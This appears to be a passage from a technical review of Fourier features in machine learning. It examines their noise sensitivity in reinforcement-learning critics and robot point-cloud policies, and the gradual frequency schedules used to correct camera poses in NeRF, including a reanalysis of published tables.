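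The exceptions were critics that started with very fast waves. Their final scales did not match those of the other critics, and their early returns were much lower. The paper gives the threshold as a $\beta$ of 0.03 but also places it at −0.5 on a logarithmic axis, which would be 0.32.

Mavor-Parker and colleagues attribute most of the increase to weight growth, which often occurs as deep reinforcement learning agents train. Doubling the weights inside a sine doubles its frequency without changing its amplitude, whereas doubling the weights of a ReLU layer doubles its outputs. At the Adam step size used in these runs, $\beta$ can grow to 2 on the walker in as few as 2,100 steps.

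Li and Pathak had seen the same growth. In their appendix, the scale $\sigma$ rises from 0.001 or 0.003 to about 0.1 on tasks with joint angles and speeds as inputs, and to about 0.5 on image-based tasks. A rise from 0.001 to 0.1 multiplies the variance by 10,000, but in the main text they describe the variance after training as "quite similar" to its initial value.

A small starting scale is therefore not evidence that the trained critic has slow waves. A small starting scale may still matter early in training, because the final scale can't be used to tell how fast the waves were at 100,000 steps, about when Fourier critics had their clearest lead on the walker. Li and Pathak suggest that smoothing helps most at the start, when the agent has little data, and that faster waves may help later. Mavor-Parker and colleagues suggest in the first version of their paper that low frequencies may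 be crucial early in training. So Li and Pathak's noise explanation could be right early in training and Yang and colleagues' underfitting explanation later.

### Two yardsticks for similar weights

The two groups describe the trained features in opposite terms. Li and Pathak expect a network with $\sigma=0.1$ to favour low frequencies more than an ordinary ReLU network does. Mavor-Parker and colleagues call the trained features high-frequency. Yet they convert Li and Pathak's final $\sigma$ of 0.05 on the running walker to a $\beta$ of 3, which is close to their own value of 2.

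Mavor-Parker and colleagues measure how many cycles each neuron's sine completes across a batch of data by dividing the range of $w\cdot x$ over the batch by $2\pi$. Most neurons completed more than a quarter of a cycle, which the researchers treat as roughly equivalent to the bend in a ReLU, though they call the comparison crude. A quarter of a cycle is a low threshold for "high frequency", because a sine can be almost straight over that distance.

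Li and Pathak compare kernel eigenvalues instead, for inputs on a circle of radius 1. For $\sigma=0.1$, with the factor $2\pi$ included, the formula for their two-layer Fourier network implies that frequency 5 takes about 21,000 times as long to learn as frequency 1, compared with 56 times for the ReLU network that Basri and colleagues analysed. By this measure, the Fourier network is much more biased towards low frequencies.

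The result depends heavily on the size of the circle. If its radius is 10, every wave completes ten times as many cycles around it, and the same Fourier network takes only about a third longer to learn frequency 5 than frequency 1. A larger radius gives a ReLU network no such advantage.

Real observations probably extend well beyond a radius of 1. In Mavor-Parker and colleagues' tests, agents still had useful policies under medium noise, which has a typical length of 1.8 on the running walker and 4.8 on the quadruped. The kernel comparison on the small circle therefore probably makes the trained critics look smoother than they are. Counting cycles on real data avoids this problem, but it describes only the first layer, and later layers can cancel that layer's fast oscillations.

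### Noise added at test time

For the noise tests, Mavor-Parker and colleagues trained ten agents of each kind per task on exact observations. Every 100,000 steps, they evaluated the agents with Gaussian noise added to the observations, without training on the noisy data. The Fourier critics used only sine features and started at the scales Yang and colleagues had used.

They chose three noise levels by hand for each task. Low noise was meant to leave the performance of both kinds of agent intact. Medium noise had a noticeable effect but left the agents performing better than untrained ones, and high noise made performance collapse. The table gives the standard deviations.

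| Task | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot, swinging up | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Finger, turning an object | 0.03 | 0.1 | 0.15 |
| Hopper, hopping | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Humanoid, running | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Walker, running | 0.25 | 0.375 | 1.0 |
| Cheetah, running | 0.125 | 0.625 | 1.0 |
| Quadruped, walking | 0.125 | 0.625 | 1.0 |
| Quadruped, running | 0.25 | 0.625 | 1.0 |

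Within a task, every reading received noise of the same size, whatever its unit. The walker's observations include orientations between −1 and 1 and joint speeds that can be much larger, so noise of 0.375 is severe for an orientation but mild for the speed of a fast joint.

At medium noise, the agents with Fourier critics did about as well as the ReLU agents or worse. They did worse on the running walker and the running quadruped. On the quadruped, where they had led at low noise, they earned about 250 late in training, while the ReLU agents earned about 400. At high noise, both kinds of agent did badly on all eight tasks.

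Mavor-Parker and colleagues reported stronger evidence in the first version of the paper, from July 2024. On the running quadruped, the gap was more than 500 against about 300 after 500,000 steps. They counted four tasks on which Fourier agents did worse at medium noise, though the caption lists five. In March 2025, they corrected a bug that had applied weight decay, a penalty on large weights, to the plain ReLU agents but not to the Fourier agents. In the corrected paper, they describe the Fourier agents as equally good or sometimes worse, so part of the original gap probably came from the weight decay.

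The choice of noise levels is another reason for caution. The first version of the paper adds that medium noise typically also produced a gap between the two designs. If that gap influenced the choice of level, the test is biased towards finding a difference. The corrected version omits this remark but uses the same levels.

Comparing robustness is also difficult when agents start from different returns. You, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Maximum Total Correlation Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the same increase in noise can affect an undisturbed agent moderately, an already struggling agent more, and an agent that has already failed hardly at all. As in Heo and colleagues' tests, the design that loses more to noise is not necessarily the worse choice for noisy data. The running quadruped is stronger evidence because the Fourier agents start ahead there but end up behind, which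 a better starting return cannot explain.

### Weight decay as a remedy

If growing weights make the waves' frequencies too high, a penalty on large weights should help. Mavor-Parker and colleagues repeated the tests at medium noise with a weight decay coefficient of 0.1, the value that worked best for both kinds of network.

Fourier agents with weight decay matched or beat plain ReLU agents on six of the eight tasks. They also led early in training, up to 300,000 steps on the running quadruped and 800,000 on the running humanoid. On the walker and the hopper, the Fourier agents did not outperform the plain ReLU agents even with weight decay.

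Weight decay also helped the ReLU agents, which then did as well as or better than Fourier agents with weight decay on every task. An ordinary ReLU critic with weight decay is therefore the safest of the four designs for someone who expects noise of this size and has enough training time. The Fourier critic still has the advantage of learning faster on clean observations.

Weight decay also improved the ReLU agents, which have no waves, so it must do more than slow waves down. It limits the slope of any network, and it may also keep a critic from fitting errors in its targets. The paper describes the penalty only as a term in the loss function, so it is unclear whether it also covered the actor's weights. If it did, it could have made the actor less steep regardless of what the critic had learned.

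### The actor that meets the noise

Only the actor runs during a noise test, and every actor was an ordinary ReLU network, so the sines' sensitivity to noise cannot have directly caused the wrong actions. If Fourier features did harm, they did so during training, by leading the actor to a policy that copes less well with noise.

One possible cause is a critic with too much fine detail. In a separate experiment, Mavor-Parker and colleagues fitted networks to the true values of one action in Mountain Car, training on half the squares of a checkerboard pattern and testing on the rest. The ReLU network learned a smooth surface that was roughly right on both sets of squares. A network with sines in every layer fitted the training squares more closely but did badly on the test squares. The researchers did not tune this network, and the agents' critics had sines only in the first layer, so the experiment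 shows a possible failure but doesn't establish that it occurred in the agents' critics.

Even a very rough critic need not produce a rough policy. Take one state variable $s$ and one action variable $a$, and leave out the bonus that soft actor-critic gives for random actions. At the best action, the slope of $Q$ with respect to $a$ is zero. If the state changes by a small amount $\delta$, the best action changes by about

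$$\Delta a\approx-\frac{\partial^2Q/\partial s\,\partial a}{\partial^2Q/\partial a^2}\;\delta$$

Any part of $Q$ that depends only on the state drops out. Consider two critics:

$$Q_1=-(a-0.5s)^2+10\sin(20s),\qquad Q_2=-(a-0.5\sin(20s))^2$$

The first critic has slopes of around 200 in $s$, but its best action is $0.5s$, so an error of 0.01 in the state changes the action by only 0.005. The second critic's slope in $s$ never exceeds 30 for actions between −1 and 1, but its best action is $0.5\sin(20s)$, which the same error can change by 0.1. The second critic therefore leads to a policy up to 20 times as sensitive to errors in the state, even though its own slopes are smaller.

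Measuring how sensitive a critic is to the state therefore does not show how sensitive the actor will be. It would be more relevant to add noise to the same recorded observations and measure how far each actor's action moves. The policy may also vary more smoothly with the state than the critic's best action does, because the actor is a ReLU network with its own spectral bias and may not learn every rapid change in that action.

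A second possible route is through behaviour, because an agent that learns to run faster may use a gait that leaves less room for mistakes. Two actors could then react equally strongly to noise but fall at different rates. Comparing Fourier and ReLU agents at training stages where they earn the same return without noise would help separate the two routes, although their gaits could still differ.

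Another possible explanation, that sines extrapolate poorly, can be ruled out because only the actor receives the noisy observations, and it contains no sines. Sines keep oscillating outside the range of the training data, where their predictions are often wrong, and Mavor-Parker and colleagues list this as a weakness of Fourier features. Noise does push observations outside that range, because it breaks the relations between readings that a real body obeys.

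### What noise does to the critic's first layer

To explain the results, Mavor-Parker and colleagues compared the output of the critic's first layer with and without medium noise in its input. They plotted the cosine similarity of the two outputs, which is 1 when the outputs point in the same direction. The similarity fell during training, further for sines than for ReLUs.

The attenuation formula gives an idea of the size of the effect. The walker's critic has 30 inputs, of which 24 are observations and 6 are actions, and only the observations carry noise. With $\beta=2$, each weight has a spread of $2\pi/30=0.21$, so the part of a weight vector that meets the noise has a typical length of $0.21\sqrt{24}=1.03$. For noise of 0.375, the average noisy wave keeps

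$$e^{-(0.375\times1.03)^2/2}\approx0.93$$

of its height. If the data cover all phases of the waves, this is also the expected cosine similarity. Repeating the calculation for the quadruped, with the same $\beta$ and noise of 0.625, gives 0.91. Medium noise disturbs these features noticeably but comes nowhere near scrambling them. The root-mean-square change in each walker feature is 0.27, compared with 1.0 for two unrelated inputs.

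The fall in similarity during training also doesn't necessarily mean that the features have become worse. When the weights are tiny, each sine is almost constant, so its output is nearly the same with and without noise. But it is also nearly the same for every state, so it is of little use to the critic. As the weights grow, the features respond more to both noise and real differences between states. A better measure would compare the change caused by noise with the change between states with different values.

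The paper also measures the similarity between each layer's weighted sums, $Wx+b$, and the result of applying the sine or the ReLU to them. This similarity fell faster during training for sines than for ReLUs. Larger sums run through more of the sine's cycle, which lowers the similarity, while multiplying all the sums by the same factor leaves it unchanged for a ReLU. The measurement therefore adds little to the finding that the weights grow. The earlier research that the paper builds on instead measures how a layer changes the similarity between two different inputs.

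### Two tables that appear to be interchanged

Mavor-Parker and colleagues report that medium noise moves Fourier representations more than five times as far as ReLU ones. This figure comes from a table of distances between the layer's outputs with and without noise. A second table gives effective ranks, but the numbers would make more sense if the two tables' labels were swapped.

| Task | Critic inputs | ReLU, published as distance | Fourier, published as distance | ReLU, published as rank | Fourier, published as rank |
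|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 7 | 7.2 | 94.6 | 0.64 | 1.72 |
| Finger | 14 | 15.0 | 156.2 | 2.18 | 9.69 |
| Hopper | 19 | 19.6 | 211.4 | 1.74 | 8.69 |
| Cheetah | 23 | 23.0 | 224.4 | 2.90 | 9.65 |
| Walker | 30 | 29.0 | 229.4 | 6.96 | 18.71 |
| Humanoid | 88 | 80.8 | 253.0 | 14.47 | 50.84 |
| Quadruped, walking | 70 | 74.0 | 253.0 | 23.90 | 57.28 |
| Quadruped, running | 70 | 74.0 | 251.8 | 24.35 | 56.41 |
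| Average | | 40.3 | 209.2 | 9.64 | 26.63 |

Effective rank counts directions, so it must be a whole number of at least 1. The published average of 0.64 for ReLU critics on Acrobot is therefore impossible. The published distances, however, look like averages of whole numbers over five runs, since they are all multiples of 0.2. For example, the humanoid entry of 80.8, with a standard deviation of 0.75, matches ranks of 80, 80, 81, 81 and 82. On five tasks, the ReLU critics' published distances have a standard deviation of exactly zero, which would be very unlikely for real distances in separately trained networks.

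The ReLU column of published distances also follows the number of inputs closely, and on the cheetah both are 23. A ReLU layer whose neurons are mostly either active or inactive across the data is nearly a linear function of its inputs, so its rank should be close to their number. There is no reason for a distance to follow it. (The counts of inputs are Mavor-Parker and colleagues' own. Their quadruped has 70, whereas the earlier conversion of scales used 90.)

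The first version of the paper also suggests that the labels on the two tables are swapped. In that version, Mavor-Parker and colleagues gave only ratios of Fourier to ReLU networks, 3.33 for distance and 7.56 for effective rank. In the corrected paper, the average ratio over the eight tasks is about 7.7 in the table labelled as distance and 3.3 in the table labelled as rank. The swap is inferred from the published numbers and is not a correction by the researchers, but the numbers are hard to explain in any other way.

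With the labels swapped, the average Fourier distance is about 2.8 times the ReLU distance, rather than more than five times. Even 2.8 may overstate the difference, because the paper's formula squares the distance and the values in the table appear to be squared too. If the quadruped's 57 were an ordinary distance, its features would have moved further than the distance between the features of two unrelated inputs, which is at most about 53 for a sine layer of this width. Taking square roots reduces the ratio to about 1.7.

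The swapped numbers can also test the attenuation formula. The paper gives the first layer's width as 40 times the number of inputs in one place and 20 times in another, so the walker's critic had either 1,200 or 600 sines. A squared distance of 18.71 implies a cosine similarity of 0.98 with 1,200 sines or 0.97 with 600. The formula gave 0.93 for $\beta=2$, so the trained layer seems to have been slightly less sensitive than the formula predicted. With 600 sines, a $\beta$ of about 1.3 would match.

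Finally, the swap makes better sense of the weight decay results. The table shows the averages over all eight tasks.

| Quantity, with labels swapped | ReLU | ReLU with weight decay | Fourier | Fourier with weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared distance moved under noise | 9.6 | 2.4 | 26.6 | 19.3 |
| Effective rank | 40.3 | 39.9 | 209.2 | 168.4 |

Weight decay reduces the ReLU layer's movement by three quarters and the Fourier layer's by about a quarter, which is consistent with the noise tests, where both kinds of agent did better with weight decay. With the published labels, weight decay would have left the ReLU layer's movement almost unchanged. The first version showed the same large difference between ReLU networks with and without weight decay, so the bug in the training runs probably did not affect these measurements.

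Distances still give an unfair comparison between the two kinds of layer. Halving a ReLU layer's weights and offsets divides its squared distance by four, but if the next layer's weights are doubled, the critic's output stays the same. A Fourier layer's outputs cannot be shrunk in this way, because the height of a sine is always 1. The Fourier layer was also more sensitive by cosine similarity, which this rescaling does not affect. The finding that the Fourier layer is more sensitive is therefore more secure than the factor of 2.8 or 1.7.

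### Why the effective ranks disagree

Mavor-Parker and colleagues found higher effective ranks with Fourier features on every task, and this holds whichever table contains the ranks. They take it as a sign that the network is more expressive and generalises less well. But in Li and Pathak's small grid, the Fourier network had the lower rank.

The two groups probably measured different layers. Li and Pathak followed a procedure for the features just before the network's output. The close match between rank and number of inputs suggests that Mavor-Parker and colleagues measured the first layer. The grid task was also much smaller and involved no actor.

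In the first layer, a high rank follows almost automatically from faster waves. If the weights are tiny, a sine is nearly a straight line over the data:

$$\sin(w\cdot x+b)\approx\sin b+(w\cdot x)\cos b$$

When the sines are nearly straight, every neuron is close to a weighted sum of the same $d$ inputs and a constant, so the layer has a rank of at most about $d+1$. Once the sines bend, each one adds a function that the others cannot reproduce. On Acrobot, seven inputs produced an effective rank of 95. This is good evidence that the trained sines are far from straight over the states the agent visits, and it is stronger support than the quarter-cycle threshold for the claim that their frequencies increase.

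The rank may be an underestimate on the larger tasks. Its maximum is 253, reached on both the humanoid and the walking quadruped. With a sample of 256 states, the number of directions needed for 99% of the total cannot exceed 254, so the sample size may have set the limit.

None of this determines how an agent handles noise. A layer can have a high rank because it computes many different functions that each change slowly with the input, and later layers can give most of them little or no weight. The rank of the actor's layers would be more relevant, but even that would not show how sharply the policy's actions change with its input.

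### Other tests on noisy observations

Nobody seems to have repeated the noise test on Fourier agents since. In 2023, Brellmann and colleagues reported smoother policies with Fourier features, which looks like the opposite result. But they used fixed frequencies, which could not increase during training. Fixed frequencies are therefore worth including in a future noise test, alongside weight decay.

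More recent work on the same benchmark suite shows how much an agent's behaviour can matter. In a study by You and colleagues, soft actor-critic agents received an extra reward for predictable sequences of states and actions, such as a regular gait. After training, they added Gaussian noise to the agents' observations on eight tasks. At standard deviations from 0.02 to 0.1, the agents trained with the extra reward had the highest average return, with scores on each task scaled by those of the best method. The study did not include Fourier agents.

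You and colleagues also examined a task in which the walker only has to stand, to avoid unequal starting returns. Three of the methods scored between 980 and 985 without noise, and the agents with the extra reward kept more of their return under strong noise. They had no such advantage on a set of robot-arm tasks, where they did about as well as the other methods under noise of 0.05. On one of these tasks, sliding a plate, ordinary soft actor-critic succeeded 46% of the time and the new method 29%.

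The noise levels in the two studies hardly overlap. Mavor-Parker and colleagues' medium noise starts at 0.1, the top of the range You and colleagues tested, and is about four times that on the running walker and six times on the quadruped. Results at these levels are weak evidence about performance with precise sensors. Mavor-Parker and colleagues' low-noise tests are closer to that case, but their results are less clear. The Fourier agents still led on the running quadruped late in training, but according to the caption to the full set of curves, ReLU agents were beginning to match or outperform them.

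Mavor-Parker and colleagues suggest building networks that switch between low and high frequencies depending on how unfamiliar the state is. In the first version of their paper, they cite evidence of a biological parallel, in which periodic patterns of activity in rodents' brains become coarser when the animal is uncertain. A robot using such a network would need a way to tell an unfamiliar state from a familiar one with a bad sensor reading.

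The most direct test would put Fourier features in the actor, where they would receive the noisy observations. Li and Pathak built their main agents this way but tested them only with noise in the targets. The formula suggests that the final scale would matter a lot. On the running walker, with noise of 0.375 on all 24 of the actor's inputs, the average wave would keep 85% of its height at $\sigma=0.05$ but only 51% at $\sigma=0.1$. Li and Pathak's actor also receives the raw observations, so it could rely on those instead. Only an experiment can show whether it would learn to do so from clean training data.

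## Robots and other systems with measured inputs

In the noise tests on simulated agents, the network that received the noisy observations had no Fourier features. Gyenes, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *Fourier Features Let Agents Learn High Precision Policies with Imitation Learning*, put the features in the policy and ran it on a real robot. Their policies receive point clouds, which are lists of 3D positions on the surfaces in a scene. A depth camera measures the distance to the surface at each pixel, and the camera's calibration is used to convert these distances into coordinates, so an error in the distances or the calibration puts points in the wrong place.

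The policies learn by copying demonstrations, so training uses no critic or bootstrapped target. Each policy is a diffusion model that starts from random actions and refines them in ten steps, given the point cloud and a written goal. Gyenes and colleagues argue that precise tasks need a high-frequency function because nearly identical point clouds can require different actions. For example, a robot holding a peg should push if the peg is lined up with the hole, but reposition it if the peg is slightly off.

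Their features turn each coordinate $x$ into 16 pairs of $\sin(2\pi x/\lambda)$ and $\cos(2\pi x/\lambda)$. The wavelengths $\lambda$ are fixed and evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale from 4 metres to 2 centimetres. The main test used 16 tasks in RoboCasa, a simulator of household kitchens, with 50 human demonstrations per task. The table gives average success rates for different encoders, the networks that condense the point cloud for the policy.

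| Encoder | Raw coordinates | Fourier features |
|---|---|---|
| PointPatch | 13.2% | 33.9% |
| PointPatch with attention pooling | 16.0% | 29.8% |
| PCM | 19.0% | 30.1% |
| DP3 | 14.8% | 27.9% |
| PointTransformer | 23.0% | 29.3% |
| PointPatch plus colour images | 21.5% | 26.1% |
| PointPatch plus colour images, pretrained | 44.4% | 48.9% |

Every encoder improved, but the gain was much smaller when the policy also had colour images. A convolutional network that received the same coordinates arranged as an image reached 39.5% without Fourier features, more than any encoder that used point clouds alone. On four simpler tasks from another simulator, ManiSkill3, only the two PointPatch designs without colour images clearly improved.

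The gains were not largest on the tasks that need the most precision, contrary to the argument about precision. With PointPatch, the success rate for closing a double door, which needs little precision, rose from 1.5% to 33%. On the two mug-and-holder tasks, which the benchmark classes as insertion, the success rate stayed at about 3% or less.

### Four tasks on a real robot

For the real robot, Gyenes and colleagues used the pretrained design with colour images. Two cameras were fixed and a third was on the gripper. They trained on 75 to 102 demonstrations per task and ran each policy 16 times per task, giving points for partial completion.

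| Task | Raw coordinates, share of maximum score | Fourier features, share of maximum score |
|---|---|---|
| Putting a cube in a drawer | 8% | 41% |
| Stacking cups | 0% | 31% |
| Placing cups and bowls in a coffee machine | 8% | 33% |
| Folding | 44% | 56% |
| Average | 14.8% | 40.2% |

The operators knew which policy was running. To limit the bias, they alternated between the two so that each faced similar starting positions. Scores could still vary a lot between sessions. The plain policy scored nothing in the first round of cup stacking but averaged 0.65 points out of 2 in the second, which had ten runs for each of four pairs of cups. The Fourier policy averaged 1.0 in the second round.

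From the largest pair of cups to the smallest, the advantage of Fourier features was 0.3, 1.1, 0.1 and −0.1 points. Gyenes and colleagues say that it grew as the cups got smaller, until both policies failed on the smallest pair, but this claim rests on the second-largest pair. That pair also had the loosest fit, with cups that differed by 1 centimetre in diameter, compared with half a centimetre for the others.

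They conclude that the features are robust to noisy depth readings, hidden surfaces and imperfect calibration. The results support the narrower claim that ordinary sensor errors do not cancel the benefit when the training data also contain them. For example, if a camera's assumed position is wrong by a constant 5 millimetres, the demonstrations and the tests contain the same shift, and the policy can learn to work with it. Testing robustness to unexpected noise would require disturbing a camera or degrading its readings after training. The experiments also did not include a run with more accurate sensors, so the results do not show how much performance either policy lost to noise.

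### Jitter augmentation

Jitter augmentation moves the points by small random amounts during training while leaving the correct actions unchanged. Each time a demonstration is repeated, the slow waves keep almost the same values, but the fast waves take new ones. A network that relied on the fast waves to memorise the demonstration would make errors, so training reduces their influence unless they carry useful information.

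For a squared error and weak noise of standard deviation $s$ on each input, the average loss is approximately

$$\mathbb E\big[(f(x+\varepsilon)-y)^2\big]\approx(f(x)-y)^2+s^2\,|\nabla f(x)|^2$$

The second term penalises steep functions. For a wave of amplitude $A$ and wavelength $\lambda$ in the output, the penalty averages $2\pi^2s^2A^2/\lambda^2$. The penalty for a 2-centimetre wave is therefore 40,000 times that for a 4-metre wave of the same amplitude. *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections* (Camuto, Willetts and colleagues, 2020) derives a similar penalty for noise added to every layer of a network, and shows that it discourages high frequencies, most strongly in the layers near the output.

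The size of the jitter is hard to choose. Strong jitter gives more protection, but if every training example is noisy, the clean readings of a precise camera differ from the data the network was trained on. *Point Cloud Segmentation for Autonomous Clip Positioning in Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* (Gyenes, Franke et al., 2026) addresses this problem for a surgical robot whose camera was precise to under 0.1 millimetres. Its method, VariableJitter, draws a new noise level for each point cloud, from zero up to a maximum, so some training examples stay nearly clean.

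The Fourier policies also used VariableJitter, so that the wavelengths would not need tuning for each task. It made little difference on eight RoboCasa tasks, where success was 41.4% with VariableJitter, 38.9% with fixed-size jitter and 39.9% with none, each with an uncertainty of more than 2 points. One likely reason is that the jitter was too weak to teach the network to ignore any of the waves. It moved the points by at most 2 millimetres in each direction, and even the 2-centimetre wave keeps about 94% of its height when averaged over uniform noise of that size.

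### Five centimetres of noise

In a harsher test, Gyenes and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 5 centimetres to every point, both in training and in use. The average success rate of the policy with Fourier features over the 16 tasks fell from 34% to 24%. The plain PointPatch policy reached 13% without the added noise, so about half of the benefit of Fourier features remained.

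With noise of this size, the six shortest waves, with wavelengths under 12 centimetres, keep less than 3% of their average height according to the attenuation formula, while the eight longest keep at least 65%. Most of the surviving benefit must therefore come from the longer waves or, as Gyenes and colleagues suggest, from an improvement in how the policy learns. Across tasks, the loss from adding noise was also only weakly related to the loss from removing the features.

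This noise is milder than it sounds because the error is independent for each point. A network that averages over 100 points on a surface can locate the surface to within about 5 millimetres. Averaging does not correct a calibration error that moves all the points from a camera by 5 centimetres in the same direction. The experiment also does not include a plain policy with the same noise, so it does not show which design the noise harms more.

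### Greater sensitivity, better performance

Gyenes and colleagues also measured how strongly the predicted actions respond to small movements of the points, by computing the gradient of the actions with respect to each point's coordinates. They split this gradient into patterns across the cloud, using a graph that joins each point to its eight nearest neighbours. Neighbouring points move together in a low-frequency pattern, as they do when calibration is wrong, and in different directions in a high-frequency pattern, as they do under independent depth noise. These frequencies, like those in an image, describe variation across the scene.

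In one demonstration of pressing a coffee machine's button, the Fourier policy was several orders of magnitude more sensitive than the plain one at both low and high frequencies. The sensitivity of both policies also rose by orders of magnitude during training.

Part of the difference comes directly from the encoding, because the 2-centimetre wave has a maximum slope of 314 per metre, compared with 1 for a raw coordinate. But this slope applies only to errors well below half the wavelength, or 1 centimetre.

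The policies that were more sensitive to the point cloud performed better here. The plain policies often hesitated before touching an object, and on the real robot many failed to learn the demonstrations. A policy that hardly uses the point cloud is little affected by errors in it, but it also cannot locate the object it has to handle.

### Which waves to use

The choice of waves mattered much more than jitter. On the eight tasks, logarithmically spaced waves reached 41.4%, random Gaussian waves 24.0%, and raw coordinates 18.5%. Training the random frequencies gave 22.9%, and using a trainable layer of sines to supply the logarithmic waves gave 37.2%. Training the waves therefore brought no consistent benefit, as in the image tasks, which also had few inputs.

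Random features did poorly here, whereas in Tancik and colleagues' image tasks Gaussian features did slightly better than waves along the axes. Gyenes and colleagues report only one Gaussian scale, 10 cycles per metre in each direction. At that scale, fewer than one wave in 3,000 is longer than a metre, compared with four of the 16 logarithmic waves. A lack of slow waves may therefore explain the poor result, as it may in Brellmann and colleagues' experiments with random features. However, adding the raw coordinates, which also vary slowly, left success at 23.4%, which is evidence against this explanation. The obvious next test would be a smaller Gaussian scale.

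### Cameras in new places

A robot may also meet conditions that were not in its training data. In *Adapt3R*, Wilcox, Ghanem and colleagues (2025) combined Fourier-encoded points with features from a pretrained image network, then tested the resulting policies with cameras and robot arms they had not been trained on. The encoding uses ten frequencies along each axis, each double the previous one. On 90 simulated tasks, they compared the full design with a version that received raw coordinates.

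| Condition | Fourier features | Raw coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Training camera and robot arm | 91.9% | 84.3% |
| Three unseen robot arms, average | 72.4% | 66.0% |
| Three unseen camera angles, average | 83.5% | 66.5% |

Moving the camera reduced the Fourier design's performance by 8 percentage points and the raw-coordinate design's by 18. This is evidence that Fourier features don't make a policy fragile to every change in its inputs. However, the coordinates were still correct because the simulator supplied the camera's new position. The move changed which surfaces were visible and how densely points covered them, so the test measures robustness to unfamiliar views more than to measurement error.

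Wilcox and colleagues also tested six tasks on a real robot. A new camera position reduced their policy's performance by less than 6%, compared with 44% for a policy using only colour images and 56% for another 3D method. They did not test the version with raw coordinates on the robot, so it is unclear whether the Fourier features explain the difference. They say the method's most important limitation is that it needs depth readings and accurate calibration, and note that depth cameras fail on reflective or translucent objects.

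### Correcting camera positions during training

View synthesis with NeRF requires the camera's position and direction for each photograph. If this pose is wrong, every coordinate computed from that photograph is wrong. *BARF* (Lin, Ma and colleagues, 2021) adjusts the poses and the network together by gradient descent, so the gradient has to pass back through the Fourier features to reach the poses.

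A single wave shows why high frequencies get in the way. Take a signal $\sin(wx)$ and a copy displaced by $c$. Their average squared difference is

$$1-\cos(wc)$$

Gradient descent on $c$ reduces the displacement only if the displacement starts below half a wavelength. If it starts larger, gradient descent settles on a false match one or more whole wavelengths off. In Lin and colleagues' encoding, wave $k$ has a half-wavelength of $2^{-k}$, with $k$ from 0 to 9. The cameras in their main test were displaced by a typical distance of 0.26. Only the two slowest waves have half-wavelengths clearly longer than that, and the fastest wave has a half-wavelength of 0.002.

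The misleading waves also dominate the correction. Differentiating wave $k$ multiplies the gradient by $2^k\pi$, so the fastest wave contributes 512 times as strongly as the slowest. The direction of the fastest wave's contribution reverses over tiny distances, so the corrections computed from neighbouring points are inconsistent and often cancel.

The remedy is to multiply wave $k$ by a weight that depends on a control value $\alpha$:

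$$w_k(\alpha)=\begin{cases}0 & \alpha<k\\[2pt] \tfrac12\big(1-\cos((\alpha-k)\pi)\big) & k\le\alpha<k+1\\[2pt] 1 & \alpha\ge k+1\end{cases}$$

At $\alpha=3.5$, the three slowest waves have full weight, the fourth has half and the rest have none. Lin and colleagues raised $\alpha$ from 0 to 10 between steps 20,000 and 100,000 of a 200,000-step run. This gradual increase allowed the estimated camera positions to become roughly correct while the scene was still blurred.

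They tested this on eight artificial scenes with 100 images each, after shifting the cameras and rotating them by a typical 14.9 degrees. The image scores below are averages of the paper's scores for each scene, because three entries in its row of averages repeat the values for the last scene.

| Encoding | Remaining rotation error | Image quality (decibels) |
|---|---|---|
| All frequencies from the start | 6.17° | 20.7 |
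| No Fourier features | 0.20° | 28.0 |
| Frequencies introduced gradually | 0.19° | 28.8 |
| Exact camera poses, all frequencies | – | 29.4 |

A network with no Fourier features recovered the camera poses almost as well as the gradual method, so most of the improvement in the poses came from leaving out high frequencies early in training. Adding them later supplied the detail. In tests on eight real scenes captured with hand-held cameras, all the cameras started from the same pose. The final rotations were off by an average of 84.5 degrees when every frequency was on from the start, compared with 0.57 degrees for the gradual method. These errors were measured against poses estimated by other software.

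### Alternatives to a fixed schedule

A schedule has to suit the scene, and it delays the learning of fine detail. *FA-BARF* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the schedule with the averaged features of Mip-NeRF, which shrink a wave according to the size of the region each sample covers. For a region of spread $s$, the gradient through a wave of frequency $w$ is proportional to $we^{-s^2w^2/2}$. This gradient grows with $w$ only up to $w=1/s$ and then falls, so the fastest waves no longer dominate.

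On the artificial scenes, this reduced the average rotation error from 0.19 to 0.15 degrees and cut training time by more than half. Qian and colleagues report a gain of 3.6 decibels in image quality, but they compare against the mistaken average from the earlier paper. The scores for the individual scenes give a gain of 2.3 decibels. On the hand-held scenes, averaging alone left an error of 1.76 degrees, and adding the schedule reduced it to 0.46. The schedule therefore remains useful when the starting poses are very poor.

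Hon, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Neural LiDAR Bundle Adjustment*, worked with real measurement errors instead of artificial ones. A LiDAR scanner measured distances with a laser, and separate software estimated the scanner's pose (its position and orientation) for each scan. They introduced the waves gradually and also held the poses fixed until a coarse version of the scene had formed. They then divided the gradient through wave $k$ by $2^k\pi$. This removes the amplification from the pose corrections but doesn't change the network's output, so the network can still represent the same detail.

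On four sequences with reliable reference paths, the average position error fell from between 7 and 8 centimetres to between 4 and 6. When Hon and colleagues restored the amplified gradient, the maps got worse on all three sequences used for this test. On one of them, the average distance between the map and a reference map rose from 34.5 to 59.7 centimetres. The uncorrected poses had given 35.8 centimetres, so the fast waves had made the correction add error. Hon and colleagues did not test the gradual schedule separately, so its share of the improvement is unknown.

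Any representation with fine detail, not only one built from sines, can produce false matches while the coordinates are still far off. *RePose-NeRF* (2025) stores scene features in grids of several resolutions and introduces the finer grids gradually when camera poses are noisy. *KeyGS* (2024) adapts the same approach to scenes built from many small 3D Gaussians.

Robot policies such as those of Gyenes and colleagues avoid this problem because training does not adjust the coordinates. They could use all their frequencies from the start, even with imperfect calibration. If a robot also had to correct its camera positions by gradient descent through the same features, the order in which frequencies were added would matter again.
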